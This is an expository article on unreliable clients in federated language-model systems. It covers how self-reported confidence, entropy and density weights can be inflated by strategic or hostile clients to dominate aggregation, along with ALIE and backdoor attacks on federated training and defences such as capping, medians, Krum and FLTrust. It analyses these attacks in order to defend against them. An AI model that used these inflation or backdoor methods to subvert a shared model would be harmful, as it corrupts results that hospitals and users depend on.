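# Noisy and Strategic Clients in Federated Language-Model Systems

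## Federated language models and two kinds of unreliable client

A federated language-model system lets several organisations, called clients, draw on one another's data without handing it over. Each client keeps its records on its own machines. A server sends work to the clients and combines their responses into one result using an aggregation rule, but it never sees the records.

Hospitals are the standard example. Privacy law and hospital policy stop them from pooling clinical notes, but a model trained on one hospital's notes often does badly at another. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting hospital admissions whose accuracy fell by more than 20% on patients from elsewhere. *Federated reasoning LLMs* (Wei, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle for companies' private code.

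In each round of federated learning, the server sends every client the current shared model. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns an update, which consists of the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages the updates, typically giving more weight to clients with larger datasets, and applies the result to the shared model before the next round.

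Language models have billions of parameters, so clients rarely send them all. They freeze the original model and train a small add-on, an adapter. In the common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the client learns two thin matrices B and A for a matrix W of the original model, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices share an inner dimension of 8, the client sends about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

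Li and colleagues built a system of this kind to extract diagnoses, drugs and tests, and the relations between them, from clinical notes. Sending only adapters cut the traffic by 98.5%. They scored the models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed items and false ones. Models trained at a single site averaged 0.648 at finding relations in notes from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, and the best federated model reached 0.860.

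Not every client benefits from a merged model. In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) merged adapters from three sources of notes. One merged model scored 10.96 points (out of 100) higher than the local model on MIMIC-III, but 1.45 points lower on notes from UT Physicians, a Texas practice group. This happened because the notes differed and an average suited some of them better than others, not because any client misbehaved.

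*Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) defines federated inference as a process in which each client keeps its own trained model, receives the same question as the others, and returns a prediction for aggregation, with no further training. Suppose a physician asks whether a patient on a certain blood thinner can take a certain antibiotic. The question goes to the models of several hospitals. Each returns an answer, perhaps with a reasoning trace (the written steps that led to the answer) and a confidence report (a numerical rating of the model's confidence in the answer). In *FERA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), clients send all three.

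Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, reserve the term "federated inference" for systems that keep the question, the models and each model's own prediction hidden and reveal only the final result. A server under those terms could not read or criticise a reasoning trace, so a system whose server compares individual answers is federated only in a looser sense. Federated inference is also not sharply separated from federated learning. In *Federation over Text*, by Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), clients write up reasoning traces from their own tasks, and the server condenses these into a library of reusable advice and sends it back for the next round. This follows the same loop as federated learning, but the clients and server exchange text instead of parameters.

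### Where a confidence number comes from

The server cannot inspect a client's data to check whether they support its answer. A confidence number is an easy-to-obtain substitute, and it carries information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) chose among several models' answers by calibrated likelihood and did better than majority voting. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual sources of such numbers. A client has four main options for producing one.

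One is token entropy. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for everything in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the natural logarithm gives H in nats. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, H is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.61 nats. An even split would give 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. The client can average H over all the tokens it wrote and send the average to the server, which treats a low value as high confidence. The idea is also used outside language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) describes a clinical system that gives larger weights to clients whose movement classifiers have lower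 entropy.

Entropy depends on a model's settings as well as on what it has learned. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares each probability, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.845 and 0.155. The entropy drops from 0.61 to about 0.43 nats, although the model has learned nothing new. Two hospitals could run the same model on the same question and report entropies of 0.61 and 0.43 only because their default temperatures differ. A server comparing the raw values would then wrongly rate one hospital as more reliable. Differences in model family or prompt length can cause the same problem.

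Averaging also discards where in the trace the uncertainty occurred. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), entropy falls over the course of both correct and incorrect traces, and their curves overlap, with clear gaps only in certain stretches.

The client can instead ask its model for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows each question with a request for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. This works even with commercial models whose interfaces hide the token probabilities. But the percentage is itself generated text, and the wording of the request may change it.

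The client can also ask its model the same question ten times and use the share of runs that agree as its confidence, so eight matching answers give 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. To reduce this, *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, 2026) searches a single trace for hedging words. When a trace had none, the answer was correct 96% of the time.

The last option is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from the network's activations whether the answer will be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy lies along one direction in those activations, and the model's stated confidence lies along another, nearly perpendicular direction. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. A client's model can therefore contain a better-calibrated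 estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states.

Whichever method it uses, the client computes its confidence on its own machine and sends the server only the resulting number. It can therefore make up an entropy of 0.2 or a written claim of 95% confidence, although the entropy may look more objective.

### How well confidence tracks accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers a client sends with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write the condition as

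$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) \approx p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where c is the reported confidence. They argue that it matters especially when one model reports to another, because the receiving model acts on the number automatically and a miscalibrated number can bias its decisions systematically.

A calibrated client can still be uninformative. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which of its answers to trust. To be useful for weighting, the reports must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

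The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so if payment is based on it and nothing else depends on the report, an honest report earns the most. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used it to score 15 models on 200 four-option questions, a quarter of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place at a particular time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%.

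Newer models also make larger errors on harder material. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its mean estimate for the 87 conjectures that passed an audit was 0.617, but it settled nine of them, or 0.103. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since choosing problems that a model rates highly favors those where it overestimates its chances. The estimates were more reliable for ranking the problems, with a solved problem rated higher than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

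*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models answer questions as agents, with models routinely stating 90 to 100% confidence but being right far less often. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence is almost always in that range, while Fable 5's varies more. A client that always reports 95% confidence gets the same weight whether it is right or wrong.

Hospitals with modest hardware may well run small open models, which can be inaccurate and overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered 16 to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Confidence computed from token probabilities was less inflated. For Gemma-3-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 50 percentage points using token probabilities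 and 78 using stated confidence.

Sometimes a model's confidence does not even rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age from the writing, and for five of them confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on the wrong answers. This is one narrow task, but a server has no general way to identify which of its questions are like it.

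Training helps models report their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration gave low confidence to most of its remaining errors. Fan and colleagues rewarded agents for both accuracy and calibration, and both improved. A server could ask its clients to use such models, but it would have to rely on their reports that they were doing so.

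### Noisy clients and strategic clients

A noisy client unintentionally sends poor contributions. One common cause is domain mismatch, where a question falls outside the field that the client's data cover. For example, a model trained on data from adult wards might answer a question about a newborn's dose by assigning a probability of 0.98 to the adult dose and 0.02 to the right one. The entropy is then about 0.10 nats, which a server would treat as near certainty. Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, even if they are concentrated on the wrong token.

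Incomplete data are another cause. Li and colleagues used one set of notes that lacked the reference ranges for laboratory tests, and ran trials in which some sites had labels for the medical terms but none for the relations between them. Other clients run a weak model. A client can also be honest but overconfident if it passes on its model's estimate unchanged and that estimate is too high. The measurements above give reason to expect such overestimates.

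A strategic client chooses what it reports in order to gain something. It may be merely self-interested. If the federation pays each hospital according to the weight its answers receive, a hospital earns more by reporting a confidence of 0.99 when its model's confidence is 0.7, even though it may be sending the best answer it has. In federated learning, a hospital may exaggerate its updates because it wants the merged model to suit its own patients. A hostile client is a strategic client that aims for a wrong or harmful result, such as a recommendation for a drug the patient should not take.

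In *Federated Large Language Models*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort the field's problems in a similar way, putting differences in hardware, data and tasks under robustness, and malicious or curious participants under security. The self-interested hospital fits neither heading well, because it inflates its reports deliberately but is not attacking anything. A defence built for accidental errors will miss those reports.

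Noisy clients differ from strategic ones mainly in that their errors do not adapt to the aggregation rule. A noisy client's report depends on its data, model and settings. If the server switches from counting votes to weighting by entropy, the client's entropy does not change. The server's designer can therefore measure how such clients err and choose a rule that does well on average. Adding clients also helps as long as their errors are reasonably independent, which they may not be if all the clients started from the same base model.

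A strategic client chooses its report based on the server's rule. Let F be the rule, r the client's report and R everyone else's reports, so that the result is F(r, R). A noisy client's r comes from a probability distribution that does not involve F. A strategic client picks the r that brings it the most gain from F(r, R), which for a hostile client is the report the rule handles worst. It need not know R exactly, since a fair guess at the other reports may be enough. Suppose the server ignores any answer with an entropy above 1 nat. This filter removes some of the noisy answers but misses the strategic ones, because the strategic client reports an entropy of 0.2. If the server then starts flagging anything below 0.3, the client reports 0.35.

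Evidence from honest clients therefore does not carry over to strategic ones. A trial may show that low-entropy answers are right more often, which makes it reasonable to base a weight on entropy. But the weight gives clients a reason to report low entropy, which they did not have during the trial. Xia and colleagues make the related point that an uncertainty signal can be good enough for flagging likely errors but inadequate for determining what the system does next. They are not writing about clients that lie, but using a signal for a new purpose can also change the incentive to lie.

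From a single report, the server may be unable to tell a noisy client from a strategic one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97 might come from a hospital whose model was never trained on newborns' charts, or from one that reported 0.97 so that its answer would count for more.

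## A five-client vote with honest errors and with one false report

Suppose a server asks five clients whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. Four of the clients answer such questions correctly 60% of the time, and the fifth, the expert, is right 90% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely before any client answers, and the clients err independently. Each client sends an answer and a confidence report.

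### The best weights

A client that is right with probability p says yes with probability p if the truth is yes, and with probability 1 − p if the truth is no. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by p/(1 − p), and its no divides them by the same amount. The factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for a 60% client and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the expert. Because the errors are independent, the server can multiply the factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

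$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{answers})} = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here s_i is +1 if client i says yes and −1 if it says no. The sum is positive when yes is the more probable answer and negative when no is, so no rule can be right more often than one that follows the sign. The best weight for a client is therefore its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, that is 0.405 for a client that is right 60% of the time and 2.197 for the expert.

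Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that a client's weight depends only on its own accuracy, not on the number or accuracy of the others. However, its influence on the outcome also depends on the others. In their example, three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to let the 70% voter decide alone. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

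In the five-client vote, the four weaker clients have a combined weight of 4 × 0.405 = 1.622, which is less than the expert's 2.197. Even when all four disagree with the expert, the odds are 9/1.5⁴, or about 1.78 to 1, that the expert is right, so the server does best to follow the expert every time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for when following one client is best. With four 60% clients, that client must be at least 83.5% accurate. If there are four possible answers instead of two, the threshold rises to 99.3%, because clients that err independently would rarely agree on the same wrong answer. The paper also shows that equal votes are best when all the clients are equally accurate.

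Log-odds weights can help in practice. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. Equal votes were right 63.0% of the time, and weights based on each model's measured accuracy raised this to 73.0%.

### Three rules in three situations

The proof assumes that the server knows each client's accuracy. A server without an answer key might weight votes by reported confidence instead, and this can work when the reports are honest. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment that sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. Across eight classification tasks, weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, gave better results than counting them equally.

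The table shows how often the five-client vote gives the right answer under each of three rules. With uncapped weights, the server weights each client's vote by log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the client's reported confidence. With capped weights, it does the same but limits each weight to 2.197, the weight for a reported confidence of 90%. With equal votes, it ignores the reported confidences.

| Situation | Uncapped weights | Capped weights | Equal votes |
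|---|---|---|---|
| All five clients report their true accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| One 60% client sincerely reports 99% | 60.0% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| That client reports 99% and always sends the wrong answer | 0% | 58.3% | 60.5% |

When all the reports are true, both weighted rules follow the expert and are right 90.0% of the time. An equal vote is right when at least three of the five clients are right. If the expert is right, at least two of the other four must be too, which has probability 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.821. If the expert is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which has probability 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.475. The equal vote is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

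Now suppose one of the 60% clients honestly but mistakenly reports that it is right 99% of the time. Its uncapped weight is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. The other four clients' weights total 2.197 + 3 × 0.405 = 3.414, so the overconfident client decides every question and the vote is right only 60.0% of the time.

With the cap, that client and the expert both have a weight of 2.197. If they agree, their answer wins. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the other three clients decide by majority, which is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The two heavy clients are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. The vote is therefore right with probability 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.648 = 0.812. Shapley and Grofman calculate 92.7% for the same arrangement when both heavy voters really are right 90% of the time.

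In the last situation the client is hostile. It reports 99% and always sends the wrong answer, which assumes that it knows the right one. With uncapped weights, its vote decides every question, so the result is never right. With the cap, the server is right only if the expert is right and the three remaining clients break the tie correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.648 = 0.583. Equal votes succeed in those cases and also when the expert is wrong but the other three are all right, which adds 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.022, for a total of 0.605.

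### What weighting costs and what a cap recovers

The uncapped rule gains 11.4 percentage points over equal votes when every client is honest and loses 60.5 points when one client lies. If that client lied on a random share of questions and all reports were true on the rest, equal votes would do better on average than the uncapped rule once the share passed about 16%. The capped rule loses only 2.2 points to equal votes under the lie, so its threshold is about 84%. These averages make both weighted rules look better than they are, because a strategic client need not lie at random. It can report honestly on routine questions and lie only on one whose result matters to it, which keeps the average high but leaves the worst case unchanged.

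Capping has a basis in statistics. The log-odds vote is a likelihood-ratio test, which chooses between two hypotheses by multiplying the evidence from separate observations. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) shows that when the true distributions may differ somewhat from the assumed ones, the test with the best worst-case performance limits how much any one observation can count.

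Raising the cap from 90% to 95% reduces accuracy under the lie from 58.3% to 19.4%. The hostile client's weight is then 2.944, so it loses only when all four others are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6³. Rozza and colleagues limit their accuracy estimates to between 0.02 and 0.98 to keep the log-odds finite. A cap at 98% allows a weight of 3.892, enough to outvote the other four clients together, so it would give no protection here. The 90% cap works well partly because it equals the expert's true accuracy, which a real server might not know.

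Equal votes avoid the problem by ignoring reported confidence. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that also ignores it when agents write conflicting entries to a common store. The system gives each type of source a fixed weight, so agents can't gain influence by inflating their confidence. But good and poor sources of the same type get equal weight, and an agent can still mislabel the type of its content.

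### Telling an overconfident client from a liar

A single wrong answer sent with 99% confidence could come from either the overconfident client or the hostile one. The server can tell them apart over many questions if it can learn the right answers. A client that is right 60% of the time gets five questions in a row wrong with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, whereas the hostile client does so every time. A server that knew a client was usually wrong could even use its answers, since log(p/(1 − p)) is negative when p is below one half, and the client's yes then counts as evidence for no. But a hostile client can avoid such a record by answering most questions correctly. The server could also try to remove the incentive to inflate reports by changing how it rewards them.

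### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure protection against the worst case with the breakdown point, which Hampel (1971) defined in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. Roughly, it is the largest share of bad data a method can tolerate, whatever values the bad data take. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) works out the standard examples. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the sample grows. Some authors, including Davies and Gather (2005) in *Breakdown and Groups*, instead use the smallest share that causes failure, which is 1/n for the mean of n values.

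A numerical estimate fails when its error can grow without limit. A yes-or-no result can't fail that way, so a vote's tolerance for bad reports needs its own definition. A natural one is the largest share of clients that can send anything without outvoting the others when the others all agree on the right answer.

Uncapped self-reported weights have a breakdown point of 0. If the honest clients' weights total W, a single bad client wins by reporting any r for which log(r/(1 − r)) exceeds W. In the five-client vote W is 3.414, so a report above 96.8% is enough. Adding honest clients raises W, but one client can still outweigh them all because log(r/(1 − r)) grows without limit as r approaches 1. If the software accepts a report of exactly 1, the weight is infinite. The mean and a plain average of model updates in federated training fail for the same reason.

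An equal-weight vote among five clients can tolerate two bad ones, a breakdown point of 0.4, and the breakdown point approaches one half in larger groups. But because honest clients often disagree, even one hostile client among the five reduces accuracy from 78.6% to 60.5%.

The capped rule protects the vote if the bad client is one of the 60% clients, because the other four outweigh it by 3.414 to 2.197 when they agree. It fails if the bad client is the expert, whose weight of 2.197 exceeds the others' combined 1.622. Strictly, the breakdown point for these five clients is therefore still 0. It would be 0 even if the server had measured every accuracy itself, because the best weights let the expert outvote the other four combined. Lowering the cap to 1.386, the weight for 80%, lets the four weaker clients overrule the expert if they are unanimous, and accuracy with honest reports falls only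 from 90.0% to 89.0%. In a large federation where all the honest clients report 60%, the 90% cap tolerates bad clients up to a share of 0.405/(0.405 + 2.197), or about 15.6%.

### When clients share errors

These figures all assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the four weaker clients run the same model and always give the same answer. Under equal votes they outvote the expert every time they disagree with it, so accuracy falls from 78.6% to 60.0%. The log-odds rule still follows the expert, but six such clients would have a combined weight of 2.433, enough to overrule the expert and lower that rule's accuracy to 60.0% as well. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are related and giving each group a single weight based on its accuracy as a group. Here that weight would be 0.405, so the expert would decide again, but the server would need to know which clients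 to group.

Real models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

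where k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes and five as about 2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent voters. Better weights closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when Kohli calculated them with the correct answers.

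Hospitals that adapt the same open model are likely to have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Rozza and colleagues' weighted vote scored 73.0%, also below their best model's 75.0%.

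A hostile client creates a different kind of dependence. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. A unanimous answer must then be wrong, so the group does better to reverse it. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 81% of the time, and reversing unanimous votes raises this to 82%. A strategic client that knew this rule could defeat it by sending the right answer whenever it expected the others to be right, since the server would then reverse a correct unanimous vote.

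## Federated training: weights against noisy clients and rules against hostile ones

A vote settles one question, but federated training changes the shared model, so a bad update can affect every answer the model gives later. The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client k trains on n_k examples and ends up with parameters w_k, the server sets the new shared model to

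$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\, w_k$$

Three hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 notes get weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting by size is reasonable when all notes are about equally useful. But the server's only source for each client's note count, n_k, is the client's own report. If the smallest hospital claims 90,000 notes, its weight rises to 0.90.

Honest clients with noisy data can also do a lot of damage under this rule. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with 20 clients, 15 of which had corrupted images. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 53.3% to 24.3% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet.

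Averaging adapters introduces its own error. An adapter changes the model by the product of two factors, B and A, and averaging the factors separately does not generally give the average of the products. If one client has B = 1 and A = 4 and another has B = 4 and A = 1, each changes the model by 4, but the averaged factors give 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A method called Flora avoids this error by having the server add up the products.

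### Weights that clients calculate

In *Who to Trust?*, Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) study federated distillation, in which clients exchange predictions instead of parameters. Each client trains on its own data and then predicts the class of every item in a public, unlabelled dataset. The server merges the predictions into one set of probabilities per item, and the clients train on those. Clients send much less data this way. In a text task, each client sent about 2 MB over 25 rounds, compared with 172 MB over five rounds for a method that exchanges parameters.

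The difficulty is domain mismatch, since a client has to guess at classes it has never seen. Uncertainty-weighted averaging (UWA) tries to give such guesses less weight. It uses the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The client sets aside 20% of its data, runs its trained model on them and fits a density model to the resulting logits, with one bell-shaped cluster for each class it has seen. It then uploads the density model along with its predictions. For a public item x, the log-density ℓ_i(x) is high if client i's logits look like those it produces on familiar material. The weights are

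$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{\tau \ell_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau \ell_j(x)}}$$

UWA sets τ to 1. Kovalchuk and colleagues found that this often put almost all the weight on a few clients, especially early in training, so they also tried a smoothed version, sUWA, with τ = 0.25. If two clients have log-densities of −10 and −14, UWA gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and sUWA gives them 0.73 and 0.27.

The text experiment used Yahoo Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, and 20 clients. The table shows the clients' average test accuracy.

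| Topics each client had seen | Equal weights | UWA | sUWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.6% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |

The gain is about seven points when each client knows two topics and almost nothing when each knows nine. Kovalchuk and colleagues explain this with a bound on the average squared error of the merged predictions:

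$$\text{error} \le B^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\Big)$$

Here B bounds the systematic error of the weighted mixture, σ² bounds the variance of one client's error, and ρ bounds the correlation between clients. The sum of squared weights is 0.05 when 20 clients have equal weights and 1 when one client has all the weight. Uneven weights therefore average out less random error, so they help only if they reduce the systematic error by more than that loss. They did not help on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, when each client had seen 90 of the classes. Equal weights reached 69.4%, sUWA 68.4% and UWA 67.7%.

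All of this assumes that clients fit their density models honestly. A client can instead report a density model with very narrow clusters and choose logits that lie exactly at the centre of one. With ten classes, and so ten logits, reporting a spread of 0.01 instead of 1 multiplies the density by 100 for each logit, or by 10²⁰ in total. Even sUWA, which in effect takes the fourth root, leaves a factor of 100,000, which would give this client 99.98% of the weight against 19 clients with the original density. The experiments tested missing classes but did not include clients that misreport their density models.

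*FedUAF* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness in a simpler form. It trains models to rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to 3 using pictures, sound and words. Each client runs its model five times on each clip with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measures the variance of the five ratings. The client then averages this variance over its own data and uploads the reciprocal as its reliability score. The server weights the clients' updates in proportion to their scores.

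The hardest setting combined very uneven client data with 80% of modalities missing. On CMU-MOSI, a set of opinion videos, FedUAF's ratings were off by 1.10 points on average, compared with 1.32 for FedAvg and 1.17 for FedMAC, the next-best method. On the larger CMU-MOSEI, FedUAF's error was 0.94, compared with 1.04 for FedAvg and 0.97 for FedMAC. But when the data was slightly less uneven, FedMAC did better on CMU-MOSEI, with an error of 0.89 against FedUAF's 0.92. Part of FedUAF's benefit also came from how it combines modalities within each client, rather than from how it weights clients.

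Zhu and colleagues then perturbed the updates of some clients, raising the share from 0 to 60%. Errors grew for every method, but more slowly for FedUAF, and its lead widened once more than 40% of the clients were noisy. They conclude that the method is robust to noisy and "potentially adversarial" clients. Their only support for the claim about adversarial clients is this test, in which the perturbed clients did not choose their updates or scores to gain weight. A strategic client would manipulate its score first. If ten clients all have an average variance of 0.25, each has a score of about 4. If one of them reports a variance of 0.001 instead, its score rises to about 1,000 and it gets 96.5% of the weight.

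### Noise that the server estimates

*WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) considers clients that deliberately add noise to their adapters. Random noise makes it harder to reconstruct a client's records from its adapter, and differential privacy is a way of choosing the amount of noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. A client that adds a lot of noise gets all of the extra privacy, but every client gets a worse model. If the server asked clients how much noise they had added and rewarded low answers, they would have a reason to understate it, so the server instead works out the weights from the adapters themselves.

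To estimate client i's noise, the server sets that client's adapter aside and finds the few directions in which the other clients' adapters mainly differ from their mean. It then measures how much of client i's own difference from that mean lies outside those directions. What clients learn in common tends to be concentrated in a few directions, while random noise spreads over all of them, so the leftover part r_i should be mostly noise. The estimate is

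$$\hat{\sigma}_i^2 = \frac{\lVert r_i \rVert^2}{d - K}$$

where d is the number of entries in the adapter matrix and K the number of shared directions. The server makes each client's weight inversely proportional to σ̂_i, so a client with an estimated noise of 0.01 counts five times as much as one at 0.05. In the experiments, the estimates differed from the true noise by less than 1% on average.

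Kou and colleagues trained two small language models with ten clients to sort news stories by topic. With TinyLlama, WinFLoRA reached 75.2% accuracy and the best alternative reached 53.5%. Plain averaging and Flora, with the same amount of noise, reached 24.6% and 22.6%. With GPT2-Large, WinFLoRA reached 79.8% and the best alternative reached 65.3%.

The weights also give clients a reason to send cleaner updates, because a client with more influence gets a shared model that suits its own data better. The simulated clients learned by trial and error how much noise served them best. Increasing the number of clients from 6 to 14 intensified the competition for weight, and average noise with TinyLlama fell from 60% to 51% of the maximum. But when clients cared much more about privacy, they kept their noise high, and TinyLlama's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 30.7%.

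The experiments cover privacy noise, but a hostile client need not add any. If it could guess the shared directions, it could make a large harmful change along one of them. The part of its update outside those directions would be close to zero, so the server would treat it as the cleanest client and give it nearly all the weight.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Other rules are meant to limit the damage from any update, including one that a client designed to do harm. A plain average doesn't limit this damage, because its breakdown point is 0. Suppose five clients send updates to a two-parameter model, and client E is hostile.

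| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Client B | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Client C | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Client D | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Client E | −100 | 50 |
| Mean of all five | −19.16 | 10.18 |
| Mean of A to D | 1.05 | 0.225 |
| Median of all five | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean of all five | 0.967 | 0.233 |

The mean is useless here, but the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the five values for each parameter, is close to what the honest clients would have produced alone. Changing E's −100 to −1,000,000 would not change the median. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With more clients, the server can drop more values from each end, but it must drop at least as many from each end as there are hostile clients.

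Krum chooses one client's whole update. If there are N clients and at most f are hostile, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. Here N is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses two neighbours. The scores are 0.14 for A, 0.07 for B, 0.06 for C, 0.14 for D and more than 25,000 for E, so the server uses C's update. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out that both versions require knowing the maximum number of hostile clients in advance.

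A careful attacker would send a value close to the honest ones rather than −100. Whatever E sends, the median for the first parameter stays between 1.0 and 1.1, but E can decide where in that range it falls. The shift is small, but an attacker can repeat it across millions of parameters in every round. The ALIE attack ("a little is enough") does this, hiding its changes within the normal spread of honest updates. Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, tested ALIE on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them hostile. FedAvg reached 84.5% accuracy without an attack. Under ALIE, the trimmed mean reached 70.6%, the median 54.0% and Krum 27.6%.

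Backdoor attacks are even harder to notice because they train the model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In two such attacks, the median and the trimmed mean kept accuracy on ordinary images at about 85%, so the model seemed to work normally, but the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time. With Multi-Krum, the backdoor worked 1.5% of the time.

### FLTrust: comparison with the server's own update

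FLTrust lets the server compare clients' updates with one of its own, not just with one another. The server trains this update in every round on a small set of clean, labelled data. It measures the cosine similarity between its update and each client's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Clients with a negative similarity get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their similarity. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so a client cannot gain influence by sending a very large one.

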